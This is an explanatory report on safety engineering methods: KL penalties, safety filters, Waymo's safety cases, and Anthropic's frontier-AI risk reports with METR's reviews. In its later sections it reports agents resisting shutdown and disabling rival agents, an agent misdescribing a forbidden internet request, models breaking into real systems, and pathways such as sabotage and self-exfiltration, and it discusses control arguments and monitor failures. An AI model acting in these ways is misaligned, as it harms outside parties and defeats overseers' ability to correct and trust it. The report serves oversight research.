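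The KL penalty comes from KL control, which Emanuel Todorov and others developed in the 2000s. In that theory, a controller incurs a penalty for pushing a system away from how it would move by itself. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) used KL control to improve a neural network that composed melodies. The reward came from rules of music theory, and the penalty kept the melodies close to what the network had learned from real tunes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) then used the penalty to train language models on human judgements.

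The best possible π multiplies each answer's probability under the reference by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the reference gives two answers equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The first answer's weight is e², or about 7.39, and the second's is 1, so the first gets 7.39/8.39, or 88%, and the second gets 12%.

The model doesn't settle completely on the better answer because the objective subtracts half the KL from the reward. Always giving the first answer has a reward of 1 and a KL of 0.69, for a total of 0.65. The 88 to 12 split has an average reward of only 0.88, but its KL is 0.33, so its total is higher, at 0.72.

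If rewards range from 0 to 1, this ideal model can't make any answer more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was. With β = 0.5 the limit is 7.4, so a dangerous answer with a one-in-a-million chance stays very rare even if the reward wrongly favours it. With β = 0.02 the limit is e⁵⁰, which is more than 10²¹ and offers no practical protection. Real training only approximates the ideal model, so it may exceed these limits.

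The penalty also applies equally to good and bad departures from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this when a programming error reversed the sign of their reward. The penalty still pushed the model to stay close to natural language, so it learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, the kind that human raters had marked lowest.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested how well the KL penalty prevents a model from exploiting a flawed reward. They trained models on an imitation of a "true" reward and then measured the true reward. For a given distance from the reference model, the penalty did not measurably increase the true reward, so stopping training earlier would have worked about as well. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

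### Do current recipes keep the penalty?

Developers who published their training recipes in 2025 disagreed about the KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January, kept it with a weight β of only 0.001. Its developers also replaced the reference model with the current one from time to time, so the penalty didn't limit the total change over the run. In March, ByteDance and Tsinghua University's DAPO recipe dropped the penalty. Mistral's Magistral and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 did the same later in the year. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept it in December, but its developers reported that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

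One reason for dropping the KL penalty is that many reasoning models train on problems with answers a program can check. A reward based on these checks is harder to exploit than a learned one, though a model may still find loopholes. Long training on reasoning is also meant to change the model a great deal, which the penalty limits, and running the reference model takes extra computation. The penalty makes more sense where the reward is a learned estimate of what people like.

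By the end of 2025, developers turned the KL penalty on or off depending on the task. Training methods change quickly, so this is weak evidence about how frontier models are trained in late 2026.

### Could a filter protect a language model?

A safety filter needs a state it can measure, known dynamics (rules for how the state changes) and a safe fallback. A language model meets the first two requirements only within its text, where the state is the text so far and each step adds one known token. The harm happens outside the text, to a reader or a bank account, and the filter can't measure those or predict what will happen to them. *Science of Safe AI* makes a similar point about monitoring in general, which is limited because nobody knows the right answer while the system is running.

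Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) built a filter of this kind in *CBF-LLM*. A second neural network scores the text, and the score serves as the barrier function h. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks how much each candidate would lower the score and removes those that would lower it too fast. The calculation follows barrier function theory closely, but the guarantee covers only the score. Formal proofs about a harm score have the same weakness.

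Choosing a safe fallback is also difficult. A chatbot can refuse or stop writing, but for an agent in the middle of a task, stopping may be the worst choice. An agent that has deleted an old database and not yet restored the copy should probably finish. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bajcsy and colleagues (2025) train a filter that replaces a risky action with a safer one. They tested it in simulated driving and online shopping, where the designers could specify which outcomes counted as failures. There is no such list of failures for a general chatbot's open-ended conversations.

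Filters are more promising where a language model controls something physical. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes software through which language models fly drones. During a real flight, a script sent the drone a target 30 m outside a virtual fence. The server rejected the command, and the drone held its position and later landed normally. The check needs only the drone's position, and hovering is a reasonable fallback, so it doesn't matter whether the bad command comes from a script, a model error or an attacker. However, the fence doesn't restrict what the drone does inside it.

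### Level of use and evidence of benefit

Run-time assurance is on the third step of the scale of use (part of a product or decision) because air forces fly with Auto GCAS. Filters over learned controllers are still mostly in research, and filters for a language model's text are on the first step. There is strong evidence that Auto GCAS helps, since it has saved 12 aircraft, but only weak evidence that filters over learned controllers do.

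Constrained reinforcement learning for language models is on the first step, or the second at most, because its code is public but no commercial chatbot is publicly known to depend on it. The evidence that it helps is weak, mainly better scores in research tests.

The KL penalty is on the third step because developers have used it to train models that they released. The evidence that it reduces harm is weak. The penalty helps keep a model's text fluent and close to that of the reference model, but Gao and colleagues found no advantage over stopping training early.

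## Safety cases for driverless cars

Nobody can prove that a driverless car is safe on a busy street, so manufacturers write safety cases, the evidence-backed arguments that safety engineers use. Such an argument can draw on proofs, tests, crash statistics and expert judgement, so it can cover systems with learned parts. (AI developers have begun to write safety cases for language models too.)

### From nuclear reactors to oil platforms

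Safety cases began with British nuclear regulation. After a reactor at Windscale caught fire in 1957, Parliament introduced licences for nuclear sites. Licences issued under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 require the operator to explain in writing why its plant is safe, and inspectors look for gaps in the explanation.

Other industries mostly adopted safety cases after disasters. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992.

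A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this platform is acceptably safe to operate". Engineers divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. They explain why the smaller claims together justify the larger one, and they have to revise the case whenever the system, its use or the evidence changes.

A safety case can look complete but contain serious errors. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for decades, and they treated the work as paperwork.

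### A small case in Goal Structuring Notation

Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. In GSN, claims are "goals" and appear in rectangles. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, explains how a goal splits into smaller ones. A "solution", in a circle, is a piece of evidence. Rounded boxes give the context. A case for an imaginary driverless shuttle between a hospital and its car park might look like this:

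- Goal 1: The shuttle is acceptably safe on its route.
- Context: The route is a private road, and the shuttle runs in daylight at up to 20 km/h.
- Strategy: Deal with each known hazard in turn.
  - Goal 2: The shuttle does not hit people who step into the road.
    - Goal 3: It detects a person 10 m ahead. Solution: trials with moving dummies.
    - Goal 4: It stops within 4 m of detecting someone. Solution: brake tests on wet and dry road.
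  - Goal 5: The shuttle can stop if its main brake fails. Solution: tests of the backup brake.

The drawing makes it easy to see which test supports which claim, but also easy to overlook a gap. Meeting Goals 3 and 4 doesn't protect someone who steps out 3 m ahead, so those goals don't establish Goal 2, even though the diagram looks finished. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised GSN and similar methods because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that supports their argument.

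### Hazards and operating limits

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car that follows cyclists too closely. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

The "context" box matters a great deal for driverless cars. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain. California's legal definition includes the area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) gives the domain California had approved for Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. The domain covered freeways, city streets and rural roads at all speed limits, by day and night, in rain and fog, but excluded roads with widespread snow or ice. If a car meets conditions outside its domain, it is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling over and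 stopping.

### Waymo's safety case

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo builds its safety case. The top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from car safety standards. Those standards define a risk as unreasonable if society's moral values make it unacceptable in the circumstances. This claim is therefore partly a value judgement, and Waymo has to turn it into criteria that someone can check.

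Waymo divides hazards into three kinds, which can overlap:

- Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by where the sensors sit.
- Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to other road users.
- In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as a stranger getting into the car.

Waymo sets out its arguments in tables instead of GSN diagrams. For each testing method, Waymo claims that the pass mark is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it. The tables also have a column for the limits of the evidence and another for alternatives Waymo considered and rejected. Favarò and colleagues added these columns partly in response to Leveson's criticism.

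One method, collision avoidance testing, compares Waymo's car with a computer model of a sober, attentive human driver. Both face simulated conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car pulling out in front of them. The test reveals little about conflicts that Waymo's car starts, so the safety case needs other methods to cover those.

### The twelve criteria for a release

Waymo reviews its safety evidence again before it deploys important new software, a new vehicle or a service in a new area. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses.

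| Criterion | What reviewers check |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the causes of each hazard and reduced the risks |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and with what result |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to its requirements |
| Collision avoidance testing | How it handles conflicts started by others, compared with the model driver |
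| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often it stops, slows or gets stranded where it shouldn't |
| Rules of the road | How well it obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | How it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | How it performs in situations that could cause serious injury |
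| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with each bug according to its worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Whether staff are resolving known risks on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff monitor the cars in service and can suspend them |

The specialists in charge of each method report to a committee of senior managers, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a limit on total mileage or a city-by-city rollout. No criterion automatically overrides the others. Favarò and colleagues say the twelve criteria are not sufficient by themselves and do not publish the numerical targets.

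This makes the process hard for outsiders to judge. "Predicted collision risk" could be a demanding test or an easy one, depending on the target. Waymo has published its method for building a safety case but is not known to have published the case itself.

### What TÜV SÜD audited

In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read Waymo's policies on how staff write claims, find evidence and manage the case, and interviewed staff to check that they followed the policies. They concluded that the programme met the international standard ISO 15026-2 and an industry group's guidance on assessing safety cases. They also audited the remote staff who advise the cars in confusing situations, watching them work for several days.

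The audit therefore covered the process. Waymo's announcement does not mention any tests of the cars, any recalculation of predicted collision rates, or any finding by TÜV SÜD that the cars are safe enough. A good process makes a sound safety case more likely, and an outside check is better than none, but a company could follow every procedure and still rely on a test that misses an important danger.

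### How many miles are enough?

Deaths are rare per mile, even with human drivers, so it is difficult to show that a car is safe using crash statistics, although they seem more direct than a safety case. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is safe.

"Driving to Safety", a RAND report, used a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, the probability of it driving some distance without a death would be e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number of deaths over that distance. That probability falls to 5% when *m* is about 3, which takes 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles. A fleet that drives that far without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

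A fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without one. After one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles in total, and after two, about 578 million.

Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, almost exactly the RAND distance. But its cars have been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human figure includes deaths regardless of blame, so excluding such crashes would be unfair to human drivers. Counting each death in full is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the national rate divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles. Either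 way, the mileage does not yet show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths.

The calculation also assumes that the fleet stays the same. Waymo changes its software often and runs two generations of its driving system, so its total mileage comes from many versions, and the newest has driven only a small part of it.

### The 82% figure

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates gives clearer results after fewer miles. At about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the figure Kalra and Paddock used, the zero-event test requires only about 4 million miles. Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

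Waymo gets such figures by comparing the rate of crashes it has to report to the federal government with the rate of human crashes in police records for the same cities. It adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and increases the human rate because people don't report every crash to the police. At this mileage, a difference as large as 82% is very unlikely to be due to chance, and critics mainly question the comparison.

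The correction for unreported crashes is an estimate. A US government study estimated that about 32% of injury crashes never reach police records. If Waymo used that figure, removing the correction would lower the 82% to about 74%, which is still a large difference.

The comparison group includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and old cars without automatic braking. That is reasonable for estimating whether replacing today's traffic with Waymos would reduce injuries, but it is too easy a standard for judging whether a Waymo drives as well as a careful person in a new car.

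Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the main author of a safety standard for driverless vehicles, argues that a good average safety record is not enough. A fleet could injure fewer people overall and still drive negligently in particular situations, or shift risk onto people such as pedestrians. Waymo accepts part of this argument, and Favarò and colleagues at Waymo want companies to judge both overall rates and individual events, because looking at only one can miss problems that the other would show.

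The figures may also be of little use for judging safety on freeways. In January 2026 Waymo said the human benchmarks in its published comparison were for surface streets, and the company's worst problems of the year happened on freeways.

### The freeway ban and the recalls

On 18 May 2026 Waymo cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides, and in June it filed a federal recall that described more than a dozen such incidents. It resumed the rides later that year. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. In early November another car drove onto the shoulder to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

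California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. A spokesperson called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incidents had continued despite the restrictions and corrections introduced after May (KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

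Waymo also filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no software fix for this yet, so it has taken the cars off freeways for now. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall by 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

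Waymo's process should have caught the freeway problem. Driving into a closed lane is a behavioural hazard, and the company had known about it since at least May. Its criteria require staff to track known risks until they are resolved, and allow them to suspend the service. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May, resumed them with corrections that didn't work well enough, and stopped them nationwide only after California had acted. It isn't publicly known whether the people who approved the return had weak evidence that the corrections worked or considered the remaining risk acceptable.

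In GSN terms, the weak point was probably the evidence supporting a claim such as "the updated car stays out of closed lanes". Something similar seems to have happened with school buses. Claims Journal reports that federal investigators are examining why Waymo cars kept passing stopped buses, and that most of the violations came after the software update meant to prevent them. When a system changes this often, its safety case depends heavily on how well the company tests each fix.

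Waymo points out that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, but this is only slightly reassuring because people on foot work in construction zones. By the reasoning in the RAND calculation, eleven incidents without an injury are consistent with an injury risk as high as 24% per incident.

The bans and recalls don't contradict the 82% figure, since a car can be much safer than human drivers on average and still handle one situation badly. They also show why a clearly defined operational design domain is useful. Waymo could remove freeways from its service within days and keep its cars running on city streets, where most of its evidence comes from.

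### Who requires a safety case

The main standard is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. Koopman was its main author. It lists topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must at least consider but leaves the format to the company. It is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

California now requires safety cases by law. The rules became final on 28 April 2026 and apply to all makers of autonomous vehicles, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Applicants must submit a structured safety case covering hardware, software and readiness to operate, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports. They must also complete at least 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.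 Since 50,000 miles is less than a five-thousandth of the RAND distance, this testing can't show much about deaths, and regulators have to rely mostly on the written safety case. Some of the new provisions take effect later than others, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

The DMV had approved freeways as part of Waymo's operational design domain by March 2025, more than a year before the new rules, so the freeway ban is not a test of this requirement.

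In Britain, where the method began, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the goal that self-driving vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. The Law Commissions' 2022 report, which led to the Act, recommended that manufacturers submit a safety case, but the Act leaves the exact evidence to later regulations, which are still being worked out.

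The European Union's 2022 rules on fully automated vehicles require the manufacturer to document that its system is free of unreasonable risk. The approval authority must audit both the documents and the company's safety management. The required documentation is close to a safety case in content, though the rules do not prescribe a notation such as GSN.

### Level of use and evidence of benefit

California requires safety cases for driverless cars, which puts them on the fourth step of the scale of use (required by a law or standard).

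The evidence that safety cases make driverless cars safer is weak. Waymo's crash record is good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers on city streets, but it doesn't show how much the safety case contributed, because Waymo would test and improve its cars without one. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked a release or restricted the service. Such decisions would be evidence of benefit if they resulted from the safety case, but the paper gives no details, and they may have come from the release review instead. No published study compares companies that write safety cases with companies that don't.

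## Safety cases and risk reports for frontier AI models

In 2024 researchers proposed that developers of frontier models write safety cases too. A safety case is harder to write for a general-purpose model than for a driverless taxi, because the model has no fixed list of tasks. The disasters that worry people most have also never happened, so there is no accident record to check the argument against.

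### The 2024 proposals and the British sketches

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: the model might be able to, but safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could get past the safeguards, but it behaves well anyway.
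- Deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the model to be safe.

The inability argument is the easiest to support, because a developer can show that the model fails at the tasks it would need to do to cause harm. But the argument no longer holds once models improve enough to do those tasks, and the developer then has to rely on the other arguments.

Later that year, in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) discussed how companies and governments could use safety cases, but acknowledged that it was still largely unclear what one would look like. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, then published partial examples.

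One safety case template sets out an inability argument about cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, picks test tasks to represent each, and shows that the model fails them. Another safety case sketches a control argument for an AI agent that works inside a company and might steal data. A "red team", which plays the attacker, swaps in a version of the model designed to steal and tries to beat the safeguards. The developer must then defend the claims that the red team got the model to perform as well as it can, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the estimate for real use is conservative.

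*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. These documents set out which dangers a developer will test for and what it will do about them. The risk reports that Anthropic writes under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, are the closest thing to a published safety case for a frontier model.

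### The argument in Anthropic's August 2026 report

The 186-page August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had by 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model, "Model 2", which was slightly stronger overall. Anthropic considers the dangers from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misaligned models has the most explicit argument.

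Anthropic describes eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe. For example, a model could deliberately do poor work on safety research, plant flaws in the code or training data of later models, copy itself to outside computers, or interfere with a government's decisions. Anthropic also distinguishes misalignment that its staff have already seen from unknown misalignment, which may be pervasive (showing up in most situations) or depend on the context.

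The risk from each type of misalignment is the product of how likely it is to exist, how much harm it would do unchecked, and how likely the safeguards are to fail. In an invented example, if there is a 2% chance of pervasive misalignment, a 50% chance that such a model would attempt something catastrophic, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would miss the attempt, the risk is 0.4%.

The report makes eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that would reveal what they do. The other seven are below, with the main reasons for each.

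| Claim | Anthropic's main reasons |
|---|---|
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The cases so far are worrying but not catastrophic, and the models seem to break rules in order to finish a task |
| 3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models with similar training showed none, models that staff deliberately trained to misbehave were easy to spot, and alignment tests found no sign of it |
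| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker versions of the same reasons, and the models are not capable enough to complete every step of a catastrophic plan |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would probably make many attempts, and staff would notice at least one |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from pervasive misalignment | Anthropic makes no confident claim here and relies mainly on Claim 3 |
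| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Staff looked for other pathways and found none they thought important |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | It is hard to plant unnoticed, and few people have a motive |

Most of the argument depends on Claim 1. If models can't hide misbehaviour, then not having seen a certain kind is good evidence that it is rare. If they can, several of the estimates are wrong at once. In the invented example, the chance of pervasive misalignment might then be 10% and the chance of safeguards failing 90%, which would raise the risk more than tenfold, to 4.5%. The eight claims therefore support each other less than their number suggests.

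Claim 5 has a similar weak point. If monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each attempt and a model makes 20 attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 88%, but only if the attempts are independent. Attempts by the same model are unlikely to be, because a flaw in the monitoring that lets one through may let all 20 through.

Anthropic set several Mythos 5 agents to solve mathematics problems and accidentally had them share files and computing resources. Agents shut down their rivals and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026). Another agent, which was not allowed to use the internet, described a forbidden request as a harmless connection test.

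Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. It said that the evidence could still support the old rating, and that it raised the rating mainly because of greater overall uncertainty.

Anthropic's risk report of 14 August lacked an important piece of evidence. On 4 August, AISI had reported on a security exercise in which Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) later confirmed that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of those runs when it published the risk report, so readers had to assess Claim 2 without evidence that bears directly on it.

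### What METR agreed with

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their agents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

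The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests.

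METR accepted what Clymer and colleagues called the inability argument but was unconvinced by the arguments from control and trustworthiness. This is a concern because the inability argument will stop holding once models become capable enough. Inability was already hard to test in June, when METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

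METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### From the pilot to late 2026

Anthropic published its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025. The company described it as practice for obligations it might take on later. The report put the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed with this assessment after both sides had revised their documents several times (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

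The agreement became more qualified in 2026. In March, METR (2026) criticised some of the reasoning in a report on Claude Opus 4.6, especially Anthropic's confidence that its alignment tests were sensitive enough to detect a problem. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) did not adequately support its rating of "very low". Anthropic still rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low", but said the risk was higher than for earlier models and that work on safeguards would have to speed up. It raised the rating to "low" in August.

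METR's access improved over the same period. On 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have, and Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can still redact confidential facts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative because Anthropic removed it, saying the details could help other developers. METR could state its conclusions freely, but readers cannot check them without that evidence.

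Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can withdraw its cooperation at any time. METR's published criticisms in May and October are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it, but METR still can't make Anthropic do anything.

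No report or review is publicly known to have delayed or blocked the release of a model. The clearest practical effect was the almost accidental discovery of a real incident during preparation for an outside review. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. In August, while collecting records to share with the outside reviewer, METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

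Anthropic also tightened its security and alignment work that month, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) presents these changes as a response to the incidents, not to the risk report.

### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, where Goal Structuring Notation began. Their main complaint is that the AI literature mostly describes safety cases written after training, to justify a release. In aviation, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of a design and maintain it until the aircraft is retired. They list hazards early and change the design to remove them. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of how they designed it, and that passing the final tests is only part of the evidence. For a model, the equivalent would be to choose training data and methods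 that limit its knowledge of weapons, or to consider before building a new design whether its reasoning will be harder for people to read.

They also object to how borrowed terms are used. One proposal would turn safety cases into fixed standards, which the method is meant to avoid. AISI's cyber template supports a claim directly with evidence and omits the argument that should explain why the evidence is enough. Another paper suggests adding "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, an idea British defence authorities had already considered and rejected.

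AI researchers argue for using safety cases on the grounds that safety cases have worked in other industries. If AI developers don't adopt the practices that made them work there, that record is no evidence that safety cases will help with AI.

The August report partly meets this criticism. Anthropic repeats the exercise every few months, covers models that only its staff use, and examines how training could have produced misalignment. It also admits to mistakes in development. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, lists several, including a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. But most of this reviews decisions already made, and the York authors want an analysis of hazards that shapes those decisions.

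### Failure modes and effects analysis

A separate warning concerns failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and score each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. A leaking brake hose with scores of 9, 3 and 4 gets 108, and a dim warning lamp with scores of 2, 6 and 2 gets 24, so they fix the hose first.

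Several researchers had suggested using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on AI systems. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objected that it is designed for hardware, whose parts break at random and at rates engineers can measure. Software instead fails because of design flaws, and it fails again whenever the same conditions return, so a second copy of a faulty program makes the same mistake as the first, whereas a spare brake hose protects against a leak. FMEA also examines one part at a time, so it misses accidents in which every part works as intended.

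Khlaaf recommended methods that start from harm done by the whole system. Anthropic's eight pathways start from harm and work back, but only for catastrophes. Khlaaf also suggested that AI developers borrow the operational design domain from driverless cars, which would mean stating limits on where and how people will use a model. Without these limits, there are too many possible hazards to assess. This suggestion has had less influence on frontier models, because developers sell them for almost any use.

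### The opposite objection

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on controlling untrusted AI systems, thinks developers should not aim to write safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Nancy Leveson made a similar complaint about safety cases in engineering.

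Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt has identified a fault of bad ones. They may be right in principle, but the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case produced a bad one even with decades of engineering practice to draw on, and AI developers face more commercial pressure and have less experience.

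The case for using imperfect arguments is that developers will release models anyway, and a written argument gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. METR could say which parts of Anthropic's reasoning it accepted because Anthropic had written that reasoning down. The reports also disclose facts that might otherwise have stayed private. In August, for example, Anthropic revealed that for eleven months its bioweapon filters had not run on about 133 million conversations between contractors and its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

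A risk report may also distort reasoning less than a safety case does. Whoever writes one has to say how large the risk is, and can answer "higher than last time", as Anthropic did. Readers might take a rating of "low" as proof, though METR's review gives them good reason not to.

### Estimating failures too rare to test for

All these arguments require an estimate of how often a model will do something it has never done in tests. A language model's output is partly random, so its failures occur at some rate on a given set of prompts, even though their causes lie in the design.

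Testing alone puts only a weak upper limit on a model's failure rate. By the reasoning in the RAND calculation, 1,000 test prompts without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the model fails on fewer than about three prompts in 1,000. A model that answers a billion prompts could still fail about three million times.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measured how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. They can calculate the probability that a model would write a particular harmful text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, even if the model never writes that text in practice. They then study how the highest of these probabilities rises as they test more prompts, and extend the trend to larger numbers of prompts.

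In an invented example with 1,000 test prompts, the prompt ranked tenth, which marks the worst 1%, has a probability of 10⁻⁹ of producing the harmful text, and the worst prompt has a probability of 10⁻⁶. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 9 to 6. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts cuts it by the same proportion, to 4, then 2.7, then 1.8. The worst prompt in a million would therefore produce the text about 1.7% of the time, although no test prompt had more than a one-in-a-million chance.

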